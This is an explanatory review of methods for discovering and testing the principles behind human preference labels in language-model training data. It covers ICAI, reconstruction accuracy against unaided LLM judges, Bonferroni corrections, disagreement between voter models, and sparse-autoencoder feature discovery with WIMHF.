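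Explainers also tend to propose familiar reasons. Most of what a language model is trained on about preferring one answer to another concerns accuracy, clarity and tone, so it may be less likely to suggest that an annotator wanted something worse. To allow for this, Findeis and colleagues used two prompts, one of which told the explainer that the annotator was trying to find bad responses. With a single neutral prompt, average agreement on the reversed labels dropped from 84% to 63%, again with wide variation between runs. This weakness matters in a tool meant to find unwanted preferences. Newer explainers may propose such rules more readily, but voting can only confirm rules that have been proposed. Methods that use sparse autoencoders, small networks that pick out recurring features in a model's internal numbers, avoid part of this problem by finding features before any model names them.

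The prompt also tells the explainer which response the annotator selected and asks why, so the explainer will always give a reason, even if the annotator clicked the wrong button. People in the choice-blindness experiments similarly explained choices they had not made. When Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in AlpacaEval, a public set of human comparisons, the explainer wrote that one should select responses with "incorrect or nonsensical logic". That reason fit the reversed labels, but the explainer could give an equally fluent reason for meaningless labels.

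Hiding the labels from the voter gives some protection. A further check is to shuffle the labels at random and rerun the whole procedure. Any principle that still passes is false, so the number of passing principles and their scores show how much the procedure finds in noise.

### Collecting rival explanations

A choice can have several causes, and a language model that explains it in one pass may name only the most obvious. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having several personas debate each comparison, which produces competing rationales. One persona might credit a story's pacing and another its ending. The method derives principles from all the rationales, and a language model or decision tree then uses those principles to predict choices.

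They tested it on two benchmarks of creative work, MuCE-Pref and LiTBench, where criteria often conflict. On average, it predicted preferences better than earlier principle-based methods and better than prompting a model to deliberate. Language-model annotators also preferred its constitutions.

The better predictions are evidence that one-pass explanations leave something out. Debate adds a wider range of candidate explanations, but a persona has no more information than a single explainer about what the annotator was thinking. A language model's preference for a constitution shows only that the constitution is plausible.

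*Beyond Preferences* (2026) adds people's stated reasons to ICAI. Survey participants preferred the resulting constitution as a whole to ICAI's. But when they rated principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference between the two sets, and the ratings differed significantly on only one of seven dimensions. Readers' approval of a whole list is therefore a poor guide to the individual principles on it.

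### How many findings luck would produce

A wider range of candidates makes it more likely that one of them is true, but also that a false one matches the labels by chance. In their runs of ICAI, Clifford and colleagues generated 400 candidates per dataset and reduced them to 100 by clustering. Suppose all 100 are worthless, each matching the labels no better than a coin toss. A test at the 5% level accepts a candidate if chance would produce a match that good at most 5% of the time, so about five of the 100 would pass. If the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

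The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 100 candidates, a 5% threshold becomes 0.05%. The expected number of false findings falls from five to 0.05, and the chance of even one is at most 5%. The count has to include every candidate tested, even those left out of the write-up.

The correction also makes real preferences harder to detect. With 200 pairs, a candidate passes at the 5% level if it matches at least 113 labels, but after the correction it needs 124. A real preference that matches 58% of labels on average would pass the uncorrected test about 69% of the time and the corrected test only about 14% of the time. More data largely solves this. With 1,000 pairs, the same preference would pass the corrected test about 96% of the time.

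ICAI's own filter is much more lenient. It requires only that a rule match more labels than it contradicts. Almost half of worthless rules would pass, and the ranking then favours the luckiest. If 100 independent, worthless rules each apply to all of 30 pairs, there is a better than even chance that at least one matches 22 or more labels (73%). The artificial datasets also had 30 pairs each, but luck does not explain those results, because the principles mention specifics such as cats and lemon ice cream. Real data has no known rules to compare against. ICAI+ mostly requires 55% accuracy on up to 100 pairs. A worthless rule that applies to ten of them would meet that threshold 38% of the time.

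Candidates selected for their high scores may have scored well by luck, and retesting them on new pairs removes that advantage. Findeis and colleagues did this when looking for biases in human preference data. They tested 400 candidate biases on 1,000 pairs, selected the suspicious ones by hand, and retested those on more than 13,000 pairs. Retesting 20 candidates requires correcting for 20 tests, not 400, provided the new pairs played no part in the selection.

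Zhong and colleagues' D5 system tested candidate descriptions in sets of 60 and dropped any that were not significant at the 0.1% level, close to the 0.083% that a Bonferroni correction would require. From the thousands that survived, the researchers picked 21 and had people check them on texts the system had not used. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, a less strict standard than limiting the chance of any false finding. With the limit set at 10%, they kept 13 of the 21, of which about one could be expected to be false.

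These corrections account for chance but not for the voter's consistent mistakes. Suppose the voter tends to judge longer responses to be more accurate, and the annotators simply prefer longer responses. The rule "is more accurate" will then match the annotators' labels on both the original pairs and new ones, so collecting more pairs will make the wrong explanation look more certain.

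## Checking whether written principles account for the choices

A list of principles can pass every filter in the procedure that produced it and still leave most of the annotators' choices unexplained. To check, researchers set aside some labelled pairs before the explainer sees the data. An executor then applies the finished list to those pairs without seeing the labels. The executor may be a language model with the list in its prompt, or a fixed rule such as a majority vote. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of labels it recovers:

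reconstruction accuracy = held-out pairs where the executor's choice matches the label / all held-out pairs

An executor's score should be compared with the score the same model gets when it chooses between the same responses without the list of principles. Even without the list, a language model favours clear, accurate and complete answers, much as people do. An executor that matches 258 of 400 labels scores 64.5%, compared with about 50% for guessing, but the model might have matched the same 258 labels without the list. Only the difference between the model's scores with and without the list can be evidence that the principles explain the choices.

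### What the judge would have chosen anyway

Findeis and colleagues made this comparison for ICAI on AlpacaEval, where four people had judged each of 648 pairs. They used the majority's choice as the label, had GPT-4o write a short list of principles from 65 pairs, and tested the list on 65 others. They then reversed every label and repeated the process. A larger run on reversed labels used 324 pairs to write the principles and 324 to test them. Each figure in the table averages six runs.

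| Labels | Test pairs | Judge | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65 | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary | 65 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| Reversed | 65 | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Reversed | 324 | GPT-4o | 33.8% | 61.5% |
| Reversed | 324 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.8% | 54.2% |

With ordinary labels, the principles make almost no difference to how many labels the models match. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched slightly more with them and GPT-4o slightly fewer. Each difference was fewer than three pairs in 65, while the best and worst lists differed by six pairs. The principles may still be true. If annotators wanted complete answers and GPT-4o already picks them, a correct list, a vague list and no list will all score about the same.

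GPT-4o's own preferences usually conflict with the reversed labels, so without the written principles it matches only 34% of them in the larger run. With the principles, it matches 61%. Part of this increase may come from the prompt, which told GPT-4o to choose at random when no principle applied. If it followed that instruction with a useless list, it would score 50%. Because 61% is higher than that, the lists must contain information about the labels.

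A list need not contain much information to help GPT-4o match reversed labels. In the smaller run, reversing GPT-4o's unaided verdicts matched 72.3% of the reversed labels, more than the 66.4% it reached with ICAI's lists. GPT-4o would therefore have done better with the single instruction "choose the worse answer", if it had followed it perfectly. Because GPT-4o wrote these lists from reversed labels, the result shows that the procedure can record preferences the judge does not share, but it is not evidence for a particular list written from ordinary labels.

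Other baselines help show how much a list of principles contributes. Findeis and colleagues adapted the PopAlign method, in which the judge makes up its own principles for each pair without seeing any labels. GPT-4o matched 69.1% of the ordinary labels this way, about as many as with principles drawn from the data. Henneking and Beger tested their list of unrelated principles on existing preference data. On 500 pairs from a public harmlessness dataset, ICAI's principles scored 60.7% and the unrelated ones 56.6%. On 500 pairs with a clear difference in quality, the scores were 71.2% and 47.0%.

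That last gap of 24 points is less impressive than it looks because the unrelated list also discouraged the judge from using its own opinion. A list containing only "select the more helpful response" would probably have closed most of the gap without revealing anything about the dataset. Beating unrelated principles is therefore a much easier test than beating the unaided judge.

A list of principles can help more when the annotators' preferences differ from the judge's. Findeis and colleagues studied a group of annotators in the PRISM dataset who reportedly ranked one model, Mistral-7b, unusually high. On 30 pairs in which the group chose Mistral-7b's response, GPT-4o matched 58% of the labels without a list, 77% with a list written from those pairs, and 50% with a list written from another group's choices.

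So the first list gave GPT-4o information it would not have applied by itself, but that information may not have been about the annotators. Mistral-7b wrote the winning response in all 30 pairs, so GPT-4o could have picked the winners using a principle that described Mistral-7b's concise style, whatever the group's reasons were. The researchers also had too few pairs to set any aside, so they tested the list on the pairs that produced it.

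### A list does not settle how to combine its principles

Clifford and colleagues divide the work among an explainer, a voter and an executor. Reconstruction accuracy depends on all three, although researchers often report it as a property of the list of principles.

An invented example shows how much the executor can matter. A user asks how to store a medicine. Response A is short and correct. Response B is a long bulleted list that gives the wrong temperature. Three principles apply, and on earlier pairs they matched the labels at different rates:

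| Principle | Labels matched earlier | Voter's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Select the more accurate response | 70% | A |
| Select the more detailed response | 60% | B |
| Select the response with a list | 58% | B |

A majority vote picks B, two to one. A priority rule, which follows the applicable principle with the best record, picks A. A third rule weights each principle by its record. If the principles' errors are independent, the odds for A are 70/30, or 2.33, and the odds for B are 60/40 × 58/42, or 2.07, so A wins narrowly. B would have won if the last principle had matched 62% of earlier labels instead of 58%. The wording of the three principles doesn't favour any of these rules over the others, so a developer can't tell from the list whether annotators forgive a dangerous error in a detailed answer.

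To measure the effect on real data, Clifford and colleagues ran the procedure on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena (the earlier name of LMArena). They used six models on each dataset, giving 18 set-ups. The models were DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. For each set-up, they picked 30 principles by repeatedly adding whichever most improved a majority vote on the training pairs. Five executors then applied the same 30 principles to between 128 and 400 held-out pairs. The LLM judge received the list and the two responses, while the other executors received only the voter's verdicts. The table gives averages over the 18 set-ups, separately for the principles from ICAI and from its refined version, ICAI+.

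| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with LLM judge, ICAI | Agreement with LLM judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority rule | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many small decision trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With ICAI's principles, the judge's accuracy is only 3.8 points higher than the majority vote's, but the two make different choices on 26.6% of pairs. Exactly one of them matches the label on each of those pairs, so only the judge is right on 15.2% of all pairs and only the vote on 11.4%. Two executors with similar accuracy can therefore differ considerably on which choices the list implies.

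A single decision tree would be the easiest executor to read, but it scored worst. Clifford and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. A tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote over d principles, where d is odd and every principle applies. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 endpoints, so a tree small enough to read has to rely on a few principles and ignore the rest.

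### How much of the accuracy belongs to the judge

The LLM judge scores higher than the majority vote, but that doesn't show that it applies the listed principles better. When the principles are vague or do not apply, the majority vote has no votes to count, while the judge can fall back on its own idea of a good answer. Clifford and colleagues argue that this explains some of the judge's accuracy.

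Their detailed results support the argument. In DeepSeek's set-up on AlpacaEval, half of the 30 principles applied to about two or fewer of the 520 training pairs, and at least half applied to none of the test pairs. The majority vote's score fell from 70.0% on the training pairs to 61.7% on the test pairs, as one would expect from rules that fitted a few cases by luck. The judge, which had the same principles in its prompt, went from 67.3% to 68.0%, so it was probably not relying on them much.

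On PRISM, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini wrote very different lists of principles, and each model then judged responses using its own list. DeepSeek's leading principles include showing that the response understands the user's concern. GPT-4o-mini's include giving detailed cleaning steps, not mentioning earlier recipe failures, and offering advice on cash flow. DeepSeek scored 65.7% and GPT-4o-mini scored 66.0%. Advice on cash flow is unlikely to explain many choices in conversations about values and controversial topics. The similar scores make more sense if both models relied mainly on their own preferences rather than the lists.

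Clifford and colleagues do not report the judges' scores without principles, which would show whether the principles help. The results on reversed labels allow a rough estimate for one model, GPT-4o. If GPT-4o alone matches 34% of reversed AlpacaEval labels, it matches about 66% of the ordinary ones. With 30 principles, it matched 64.1% in Clifford and colleagues' test. The prompts and test pairs differ, so the two-point gap means little, but there is no sign that the principles helped.

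When principles conflict, a judge's own priorities can also decide which one prevails. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to judge which response in each pair was favored by each of 21 general principles, across two safety datasets. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. By recording which principles prevailed in these cases, the researchers could rank them by their importance to the annotators and to several models.

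On one of the datasets, HH-RLHF, GPT-4o ordered about 35% of the possible pairs of principles differently from the annotators. DeepSeek-V3 differed on 53% of pairs, and a reward model trained on the labels differed on 14%. When two principles conflict, a general-purpose judge may therefore favor the wrong one, even if the list of principles is correct.

A better rule for resolving conflicts would not recover every label, either. In HH-RLHF pairs where at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it, the annotators still chose the other response 28.9% of the time. The list may have lacked the principle that mattered, the voter may have misapplied one, or the annotators may have been careless. Reconstruction accuracy does not distinguish between these causes.

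### Two models can read one principle differently

An executor that counts votes can be no more reliable than the model casting them. Clifford and colleagues had all six models vote on the same sample of ICAI's principles. When two different models both marked a principle as applicable, they voted for the same response 72.2% of the time. When one model voted twice on the same principles, its votes matched 80.5% of the time.

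Different models disagree on 27.8% of votes, but a single model disagrees with itself on 19.5%, so switching models probably accounts for only about eight points of the disagreement. The average also depends heavily on one weak voter, GPT-5.4-nano. Without it, agreement between models is about 75%, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek agreed on 79.9% of votes, almost as often as a model agrees with itself. Strong models therefore seem to interpret most principles similarly.

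The models agreed more often, 82.8% of the time, about whether a principle applied at all, but agreement this high can arise by chance. Two voters who each applied a principle to a random 10% of pairs would agree on 82% of all pairs, mostly because both would say that it didn't apply. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found the same problem in safety judgments, where models often agreed only because they gave nearly everything the same label, such as "safe".

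Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the responses are in random order, chance agreement on a vote is 50%, and kappa is about 0.44 for two different models and 0.61 for one model voting twice.

More carefully written criteria do not remove the disagreement. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict on 78.5% of 2,793 judgments about whether a research report met a specific criterion, with a kappa of 0.53. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic and o3 flagged 35.5%. The researchers read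 the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the specification, not from oversights. The figures from both papers aren't directly comparable with votes on pairs because they concern single responses, but the difficulty is similar.

Using the same model to judge which way the principles point and to make the choices can hide the problem. GPT-4o did both in Buyl and colleagues' experiment. When the principles all pointed the same way, it chose against them in fewer than 1% of cases, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3 on HH-RLHF. GPT-4o's low rate mostly reflects agreement with its own judgments about the principles.

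Changing the judge can matter even more. Findeis and colleagues gave other models the best list that GPT-4o had written from reversed labels. With the list, GPT-4o matched 70.0% of the labels, Claude 3 Haiku 59.7% and Claude 3 Opus 58.9%. All three did much better than they had without it, so the list also helps other models, but part of GPT-4o's score depended on using the same model that wrote the list.

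### How far better principles help

Clifford and colleagues address these problems by improving the principles. ICAI+'s rewritten principles often contain exceptions. For example, one favours concrete details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity". Such exceptions settle in advance conflicts that ICAI would leave to the executor.

The refined principles raise agreement between the judge and the majority vote from 73.4% to 78.4% and shrink the accuracy gap between them from 3.8 points to 0.9. With ICAI+, using the majority vote instead of the judge therefore loses almost no accuracy. It also makes the result checkable, because anyone can recompute the vote from the recorded verdicts, which isn't possible when a judge combines 30 principles in a way nobody can inspect.

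The two executors still disagree on more than a fifth of pairs, and on those pairs the judge is right only about 52% of the time. Agreement between different voters hardly changed, at 73.0%. Agreement about whether a principle applies fell slightly, to 80.9%, perhaps because exceptions make the principles harder to apply. The judge still fails to recover about a third of the labels.

Refining the principles one at a time also improves the list as a whole only slightly. In the GPT-4o set-up on Chatbot Arena, refinement raised the average share of training pairs to which a principle applied from 13% to 76%, but the judge's accuracy on the test pairs rose only from 58.8% to 59.8%. Principles that apply widely may repeat one another or describe choices the judge would have made without them.

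The executors may also agree more because many refined principles are broad. One, for example, favours the most correct and complete essential information, and deciding which response satisfies it is close to deciding which response is better. The voter is also instructed to choose the response that fits better overall when it is uncertain, which encourages this kind of judgment. The majority vote may then resemble the judge because the same model has made the same overall judgment 30 times. Clifford and colleagues did not test this possibility.

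In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models score texts by a written rubric, found the clauses on which the models disagreed most, and had one of the models rewrite those clauses more clearly. On a set of news summaries, agreement between the models rose from 0.58 to 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, the procedure had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

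The editing model never saw human labels, so it could make an unclear clause precise without knowing which meaning people intended. ICAI+ does use human labels, and the majority vote's accuracy rose by 3.9 points along with its agreement with the judge. The refined principles therefore improved more than agreement between models. But refinement shouldn't aim for that agreement, because models can converge on a reading that the annotators did not share.

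### Reporting the result

Any report of reconstruction accuracy should include the same judge's accuracy on the same pairs without the list. It also helps to count the choices that the list changed. Suppose a judge matches 680 of 1,000 labels without the list and 700 with it. If the list corrected 60 choices and spoiled 40, the probability of a split at least that favourable by chance would be about 3%. If it corrected 200 and spoiled 180, the probability would be about one in six. The gain is two points in both cases, but only the first is reasonable evidence that the principles help. The corrected pairs are also the best ones to read, since they show what the list added to what the judge already applied.

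The next step is to replace the judge with a majority vote over the same principles, which takes little extra work because the votes already exist. If the vote is far less accurate than the judge, the judge is probably using something that the list leaves out. If the accuracies are close but the choices differ, the pairs on which they differ show which conflicts between principles the list doesn't settle. A person should then check the labels for those pairs, add the missing priority or exception to the list, and test the new version on fresh pairs.

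The last step is to replace the voter with a model from another company and run the original voter twice for comparison. A principle whose votes change between two runs of one model is too unclear to support any conclusion. If its votes are stable within each model but differ between the two models, the wording has at least two readings, and the report should state which one produced the score. Single principles can be checked the same way. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) scores each principle as its kappa against the labels times the share of pairs to which it applies. With chance agreement set at 50%, this equals the margin by which ICAI ranks its rules, divided by the number of pairs. The score needs no executor, but it can still change with the voter.

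## Finding features in the preference data first and naming them afterwards

Every list of principles so far began with a language model guessing why someone chose a response. Movva and colleagues reverse the order with WIMHF (*What's In My Human Feedback?*), which first uses statistics to find how paired responses regularly differ, then has a language model describe each difference. The method can therefore find an odd preference as easily as a familiar one, as long as the responses differ on it often enough.

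### Turning a pair of responses into a few numbers

Movva and colleagues turn each response into 1,536 numbers with an embedding model, the kind of tool ICAI uses to group similar rules. For each pair, they subtract response B's numbers from response A's. This cancels out much of what the responses share, such as their subject, so a pair about tax and a pair about soup can produce similar numbers if one response in each is a refusal. The result captures how the two responses differ, but nobody can tell what any single number in it means.

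A sparse autoencoder, trained separately for each dataset, represents those numbers with a few features. Its encoder computes 32 weighted sums of the differences, keeps the largest and sets the rest to zero, which leaves about four active features per pair. Its decoder approximates all 1,536 differences from those few values, and training adjusts both halves to reduce the error. Because so few features are active for each pair, the approximation is best when each feature captures a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one response refusing while the other complies.

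Many sparse autoencoders allow only positive values, so a zero could mean that neither response has an attribute or that response B has it. The researchers therefore let features take either sign. If a feature tracks emojis, a positive value means response A has more of them, a negative value means B does, and zero means emojis play no part in the pair. They also train the first eight features to rebuild the differences without the other 24, which encourages a mix of broad and narrow features.

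### Naming a feature and testing the name

To name a feature, the researchers show GPT-5 five pairs from the top 5% of its values and ask for the one concrete attribute that separates the responses in all of them. They repeat this with different pairs to get five candidate names. GPT-5-mini then receives a name and 300 other pairs in which the feature is active. It decides whether the name fits response A better (+1), response B better (−1) or neither (0). The name's fidelity is

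fidelity = correlation(feature's value, GPT-5-mini's verdict)

A perfect name would have a fidelity of 1 and an irrelevant one about 0. The researchers keep the candidate name with the highest fidelity, but drop the feature if even that correlation isn't statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of features.

Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed. When the researchers skipped the autoencoder and tried to name the 32 embedding numbers that varied most, only 12.7 passed. With principal components, a standard way of summarising variation, only 4.9 did. So the autoencoder helps produce features that a model can name.

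The test is fairly easy to pass, though. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation in a feature. The average fidelity was 0.33, which corresponds to about 11%. Some shortfall is unavoidable, because a verdict with three possible values cannot match a graded feature exactly. The test also covers only pairs in which the feature is active, so it can't detect a name that is too broad. If a feature responds only to refusals of sexual requests, the name "refuses the request" could score well, although it would also fit many pairs in which the feature is zero.

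### What the data can measure and what annotators express

Neither finding the features nor naming them uses the preference labels, so a developer can inspect the named features before paying anyone to annotate the data. These features describe the dataset's measurable preferences, which are the attributes on which paired responses differ often enough for labels to reveal a preference.

PRISM and Community Alignment show why this is useful. Both datasets gave annotators the same instructions, to start conversations about values, but their features differ. PRISM used responses from 21 different models, and its features mostly concern style, tone and whether the response engages with the question at all. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with "diverse values", and its features mostly concern content, such as luxury versus budget travel. A developer who wants to know whether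 people like blunt refusals would learn more from PRISM, regardless of how many annotators each dataset has.

The labels enter in the last step, which looks for expressed preferences. For each named feature, the researchers fit

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β × feature's value + γ × difference in word count)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The coefficient β gives the direction and strength of the preference. The last term holds length constant, so a feature gets no credit merely because longer responses tend to have it, and α absorbs any general tendency to pick response A.

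They also report a more readable figure, the average gap in response A's predicted chance of winning between pairs where A has the feature and pairs where response B does. For refusals on LMArena, the gap is −31 points, so a response that refuses wins roughly 35% of the time and the other response wins 65%.

Responses in a preference dataset can differ on an attribute without annotators showing any preference about it. On LMArena, only 7 of the 22 named features predicted the votes, whereas 29 of 31 did on Community Alignment. In a dataset of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, 15% of pairs differed in whether the responses gave concrete, actionable advice. The effect on winning was zero, which is some evidence that voters were indifferent to such advice.

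Expressed preferences also differ between datasets. The researchers had GPT-5-mini apply the same feature names to 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. A critical stance helped on Reddit but hurt on Community Alignment. Developers often mix such datasets, so a description of one may not fit the reward signal they train on. The comparison also shows that some of the names can be used to detect a preference without the autoencoder's numbers.

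### How well the features predict the choices

Movva and colleagues tested how well all 32 features together predict the labels, and compared them with a reward model trained on the same data. They report the AUC, which is the probability that the predictor gives response A a higher chance of being chosen in a pair where annotators chose A than in a pair where they chose B. Guessing scores 0.5. The table also includes a linear predictor that uses all 1,536 embedding differences.

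| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

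The average of 67% is impressive for about four active features per pair, but the percentage varies widely between datasets. The features predict preferences almost as well as the reward model on LMArena, but leave out most of what it has learned on HH-RLHF. A developer should therefore calculate the percentage for their own dataset before treating the list of features as a summary of it.

On average, about two-thirds of the gap between the features and the reward model is present in the full embeddings, so a better autoencoder could close only about a third of it. Some of the rest may arise because WIMHF embeds only the responses, not the prompts. Letting the prompt change the effect of the response raised the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below the reward model's 0.789.

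In this test, a regression rather than an LLM judge predicts the choices, so a judge's own idea of a good answer can't raise the score, as it can with reconstruction accuracy. But the regression uses the autoencoder's numbers, not the names. Most names capture their features only loosely, so someone who had only the 32 phrases would probably predict the choices less well than these figures suggest.

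Another check compared the feature names with annotators' written explanations. Of these explanations, 60.4% matched at least one of the pair's four active features, while 33.3% matched at least one of four inactive features picked at random. So the active features do concern things that annotators mention. However, the matching instructions ignored direction, so if an annotator praised a response for discussing AI, the feature "does not discuss AI" counted as a match. Active features also describe real differences between the responses by design, so an explanation that mentions any real difference has a good chance of matching, even if something else decided the choice.

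In the other check, three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 features that predicted preferences. By the median rating, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. These ratings show that the explanations are plausible but don't test whether they are faithful.

### Comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI

Movva and colleagues also ran ICAI, which starts from a language model's proposals, on five datasets. They took each method's top ten features on each dataset and counted how many predicted the labels with length and the method's other features held constant. 43 of WIMHF's 50 features did, compared with 28 of ICAI's 50. When they put both sets in the same regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21, so each method found preferences that the other missed.

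ICAI missed some of the largest effects, including LMArena voters' preference for unsafe responses and for headings and lists, and the penalty for sustainability on Community Alignment. Its principles were usually broader, such as answering the question directly and with specifics. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the broader principles did better in the joint test, by eight features to four.

The comparison gives WIMHF an advantage because its features enter the regression as graded numbers that the autoencoder fitted to the dataset, while ICAI's enter as a language model's verdicts on written principles. The comparison is therefore good evidence that WIMHF finds more predictive features, but weaker evidence that its written descriptions are better. To compare the descriptions, a researcher could have the same language model apply both sets to the same preference pairs.

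### The right words and the wrong reading

Even an accurate feature name can mislead. The researchers attribute the 34-point penalty for sustainability content on Community Alignment to the content being irrelevant, although the penalty looks like indifference to the environment.

The pairs support this reading. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The chosen response suggested a black tuxedo, while the rejected one began by insisting that sustainability should come first and recommended renting or thrift shops. A beginner wanted help building a website, and the rejected response opened with the environmental impact of web hosting. The dataset's creators had told a model to express diverse values when generating the responses, which is probably why it brought up sustainability in answers to unrelated questions.

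Other features of the dataset fit this account. Practical answers that avoid ethical or philosophical reframing have a gap of +36 points, and cultural or spiritual reflections have a gap of −25. Responses that emphasise community or technology also tend to lose. A single preference for answering the question could produce most of these effects, but it doesn't obviously explain the 17-point advantage of responses that promote traditional, cautious choices and respect for authority.

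Irrelevance is a good explanation for why annotators disliked sustainability content on average, but how strongly they disliked it seems to have depended partly on their values. The effect of such content varied with their politics and country by more than chance would explain. The researchers also estimated a separate coefficient for each annotator, and for sustainability these had a mean of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22. If the coefficients follow a normal distribution, about one annotator in ten favoured such content.

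The researchers reached their interpretation by reading examples. Estimating the effect separately for prompts about the environment would test it more directly. If the penalty disappeared on those prompts, irrelevance would be the likely cause. If the dataset had too few of them, the researchers could not use it to measure the preference where it matters most.

For refusals on LMArena, reading the pairs supported the obvious interpretation, because the pairs with the highest values mostly contrasted a justified refusal with a harmful answer. A reader could not have told from the name alone which of the two features needed closer checking.

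### What the features and their names miss

The regressions measure only correlation. Each main estimate controls only for length, so when two features often occur together, the effect of one can be wrongly attributed to the other. The researchers checked one such case. LMArena voters tended to reject responses that avoided sexual content, which might only reflect their dislike of refusals. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for the refusal feature, and after they removed pairs with an explicit refusal. This kind of check works only for attributes that someone has identified, and the real cause may not be among them.

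Short names also lose detail. On Reddit, "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" has a gap of +29 points, while "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" has a gap of −10. A reader can't tell from the names why one helps and the other hurts. This may be partly because the analysis controls for length. With word count held constant, the coefficient on a feature that mostly tracks length reflects whatever else distinguishes those responses, which the name may not mention. The researchers recommend treating names as a starting point and reading pairs with high, middling and low values.

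A single coefficient can also hide disagreement among annotators. On Community Alignment, using prose instead of lists has the largest negative gap (−48 points), so "annotators prefer lists" is correct on average, but the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose.

The embeddings are another limitation. Two answers about a medicine that differ only in the dose may have almost identical embeddings, even if one answer is dangerous. Movva and colleagues expected embeddings to capture correctness poorly, so they tried to remove prompts with objectively correct answers, including those about mathematics and code. WIMHF is therefore poorly suited to discovering whether annotators reward confident errors. It also describes only the preference data, whereas *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* puts the autoencoder inside the reward model.

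The number of features also affects completeness. On Community Alignment, an autoencoder with 128 features found 72 distinct ones that a model could name, while the standard autoencoder with 32 features found 24. The researchers kept the smaller number because, across the datasets, adding features increased repetition without improving predictions. That is reasonable for a summary, but predictive performance is a poor measure of completeness. A preference for dangerous advice that affects one pair in 500 would hardly change the AUC, but a developer would still want to know about it.

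Finally, the list of features can change between runs. The researchers repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with another embedding model and with a different random starting point, and matched each feature to the closest one in the new run. Most of the examples they give are very similar. In one, however, the closest match to a feature for withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act is a feature for brief responses without specific information. A developer would respond differently to those two findings, so it is worth running the method more than once and relying mainly on features that recur.

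### Letting language models propose the dimensions

Other methods also reduce responses to a set of named features but let a language model suggest them. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, had GPT-4o compare each text with five others and propose yes-or-no features. After removing duplicates and any feature present in fewer than 5% of texts, they built a list by repeatedly adding the feature that most helped a smaller model predict each text, word by word, from the names of the features it has.

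That selection doesn't use preference labels, so it can't favour features because they happen to match annotators' choices by chance. But for their preference experiments, the researchers extracted features only from preferred responses, 1,000 from each of two datasets. They could therefore have missed attributes found mainly in rejected responses, and developers often need to know what annotators penalise.

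GPT-4 then scored responses from 1 to 10 on each feature, and a linear model used the scores to predict preferences. On HH-RLHF, the model was 68.1% accurate with 50 automatic features and 68.9% accurate with 14 features written by experts. On the Reddit data, the figures were 67.9% and 65.9%. With only 14 automatic features, accuracy was 65.5% on HH-RLHF and 65.8% on Reddit. Automatic features therefore predict preferences about as well as expert ones, but it may take more of them.

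The HH-RLHF result is much better than WIMHF's, whose AUC of 0.587 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 56%. The two teams prepared the data differently, so the size of the difference is uncertain. GPT-4 reads the responses directly and may pick up details that embeddings lose. It may also score responses it prefers higher on every feature, in which case some of the accuracy comes from GPT-4's own preferences, as can happen with an LLM judge that applies a list of principles.

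In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) combine dimensions proposed by a language model with embeddings. The model is given pairs of options, but not people's choices, and writes reasons for choosing each option. It condenses the reasons into 10 to 15 named dimensions and judges which of two options ranks higher on each. The researchers turn these judgments into scores and, for each dimension, find the direction in the embeddings that best predicts its scores. This reverses the order in WIMHF, which finds directions first and names them afterwards.

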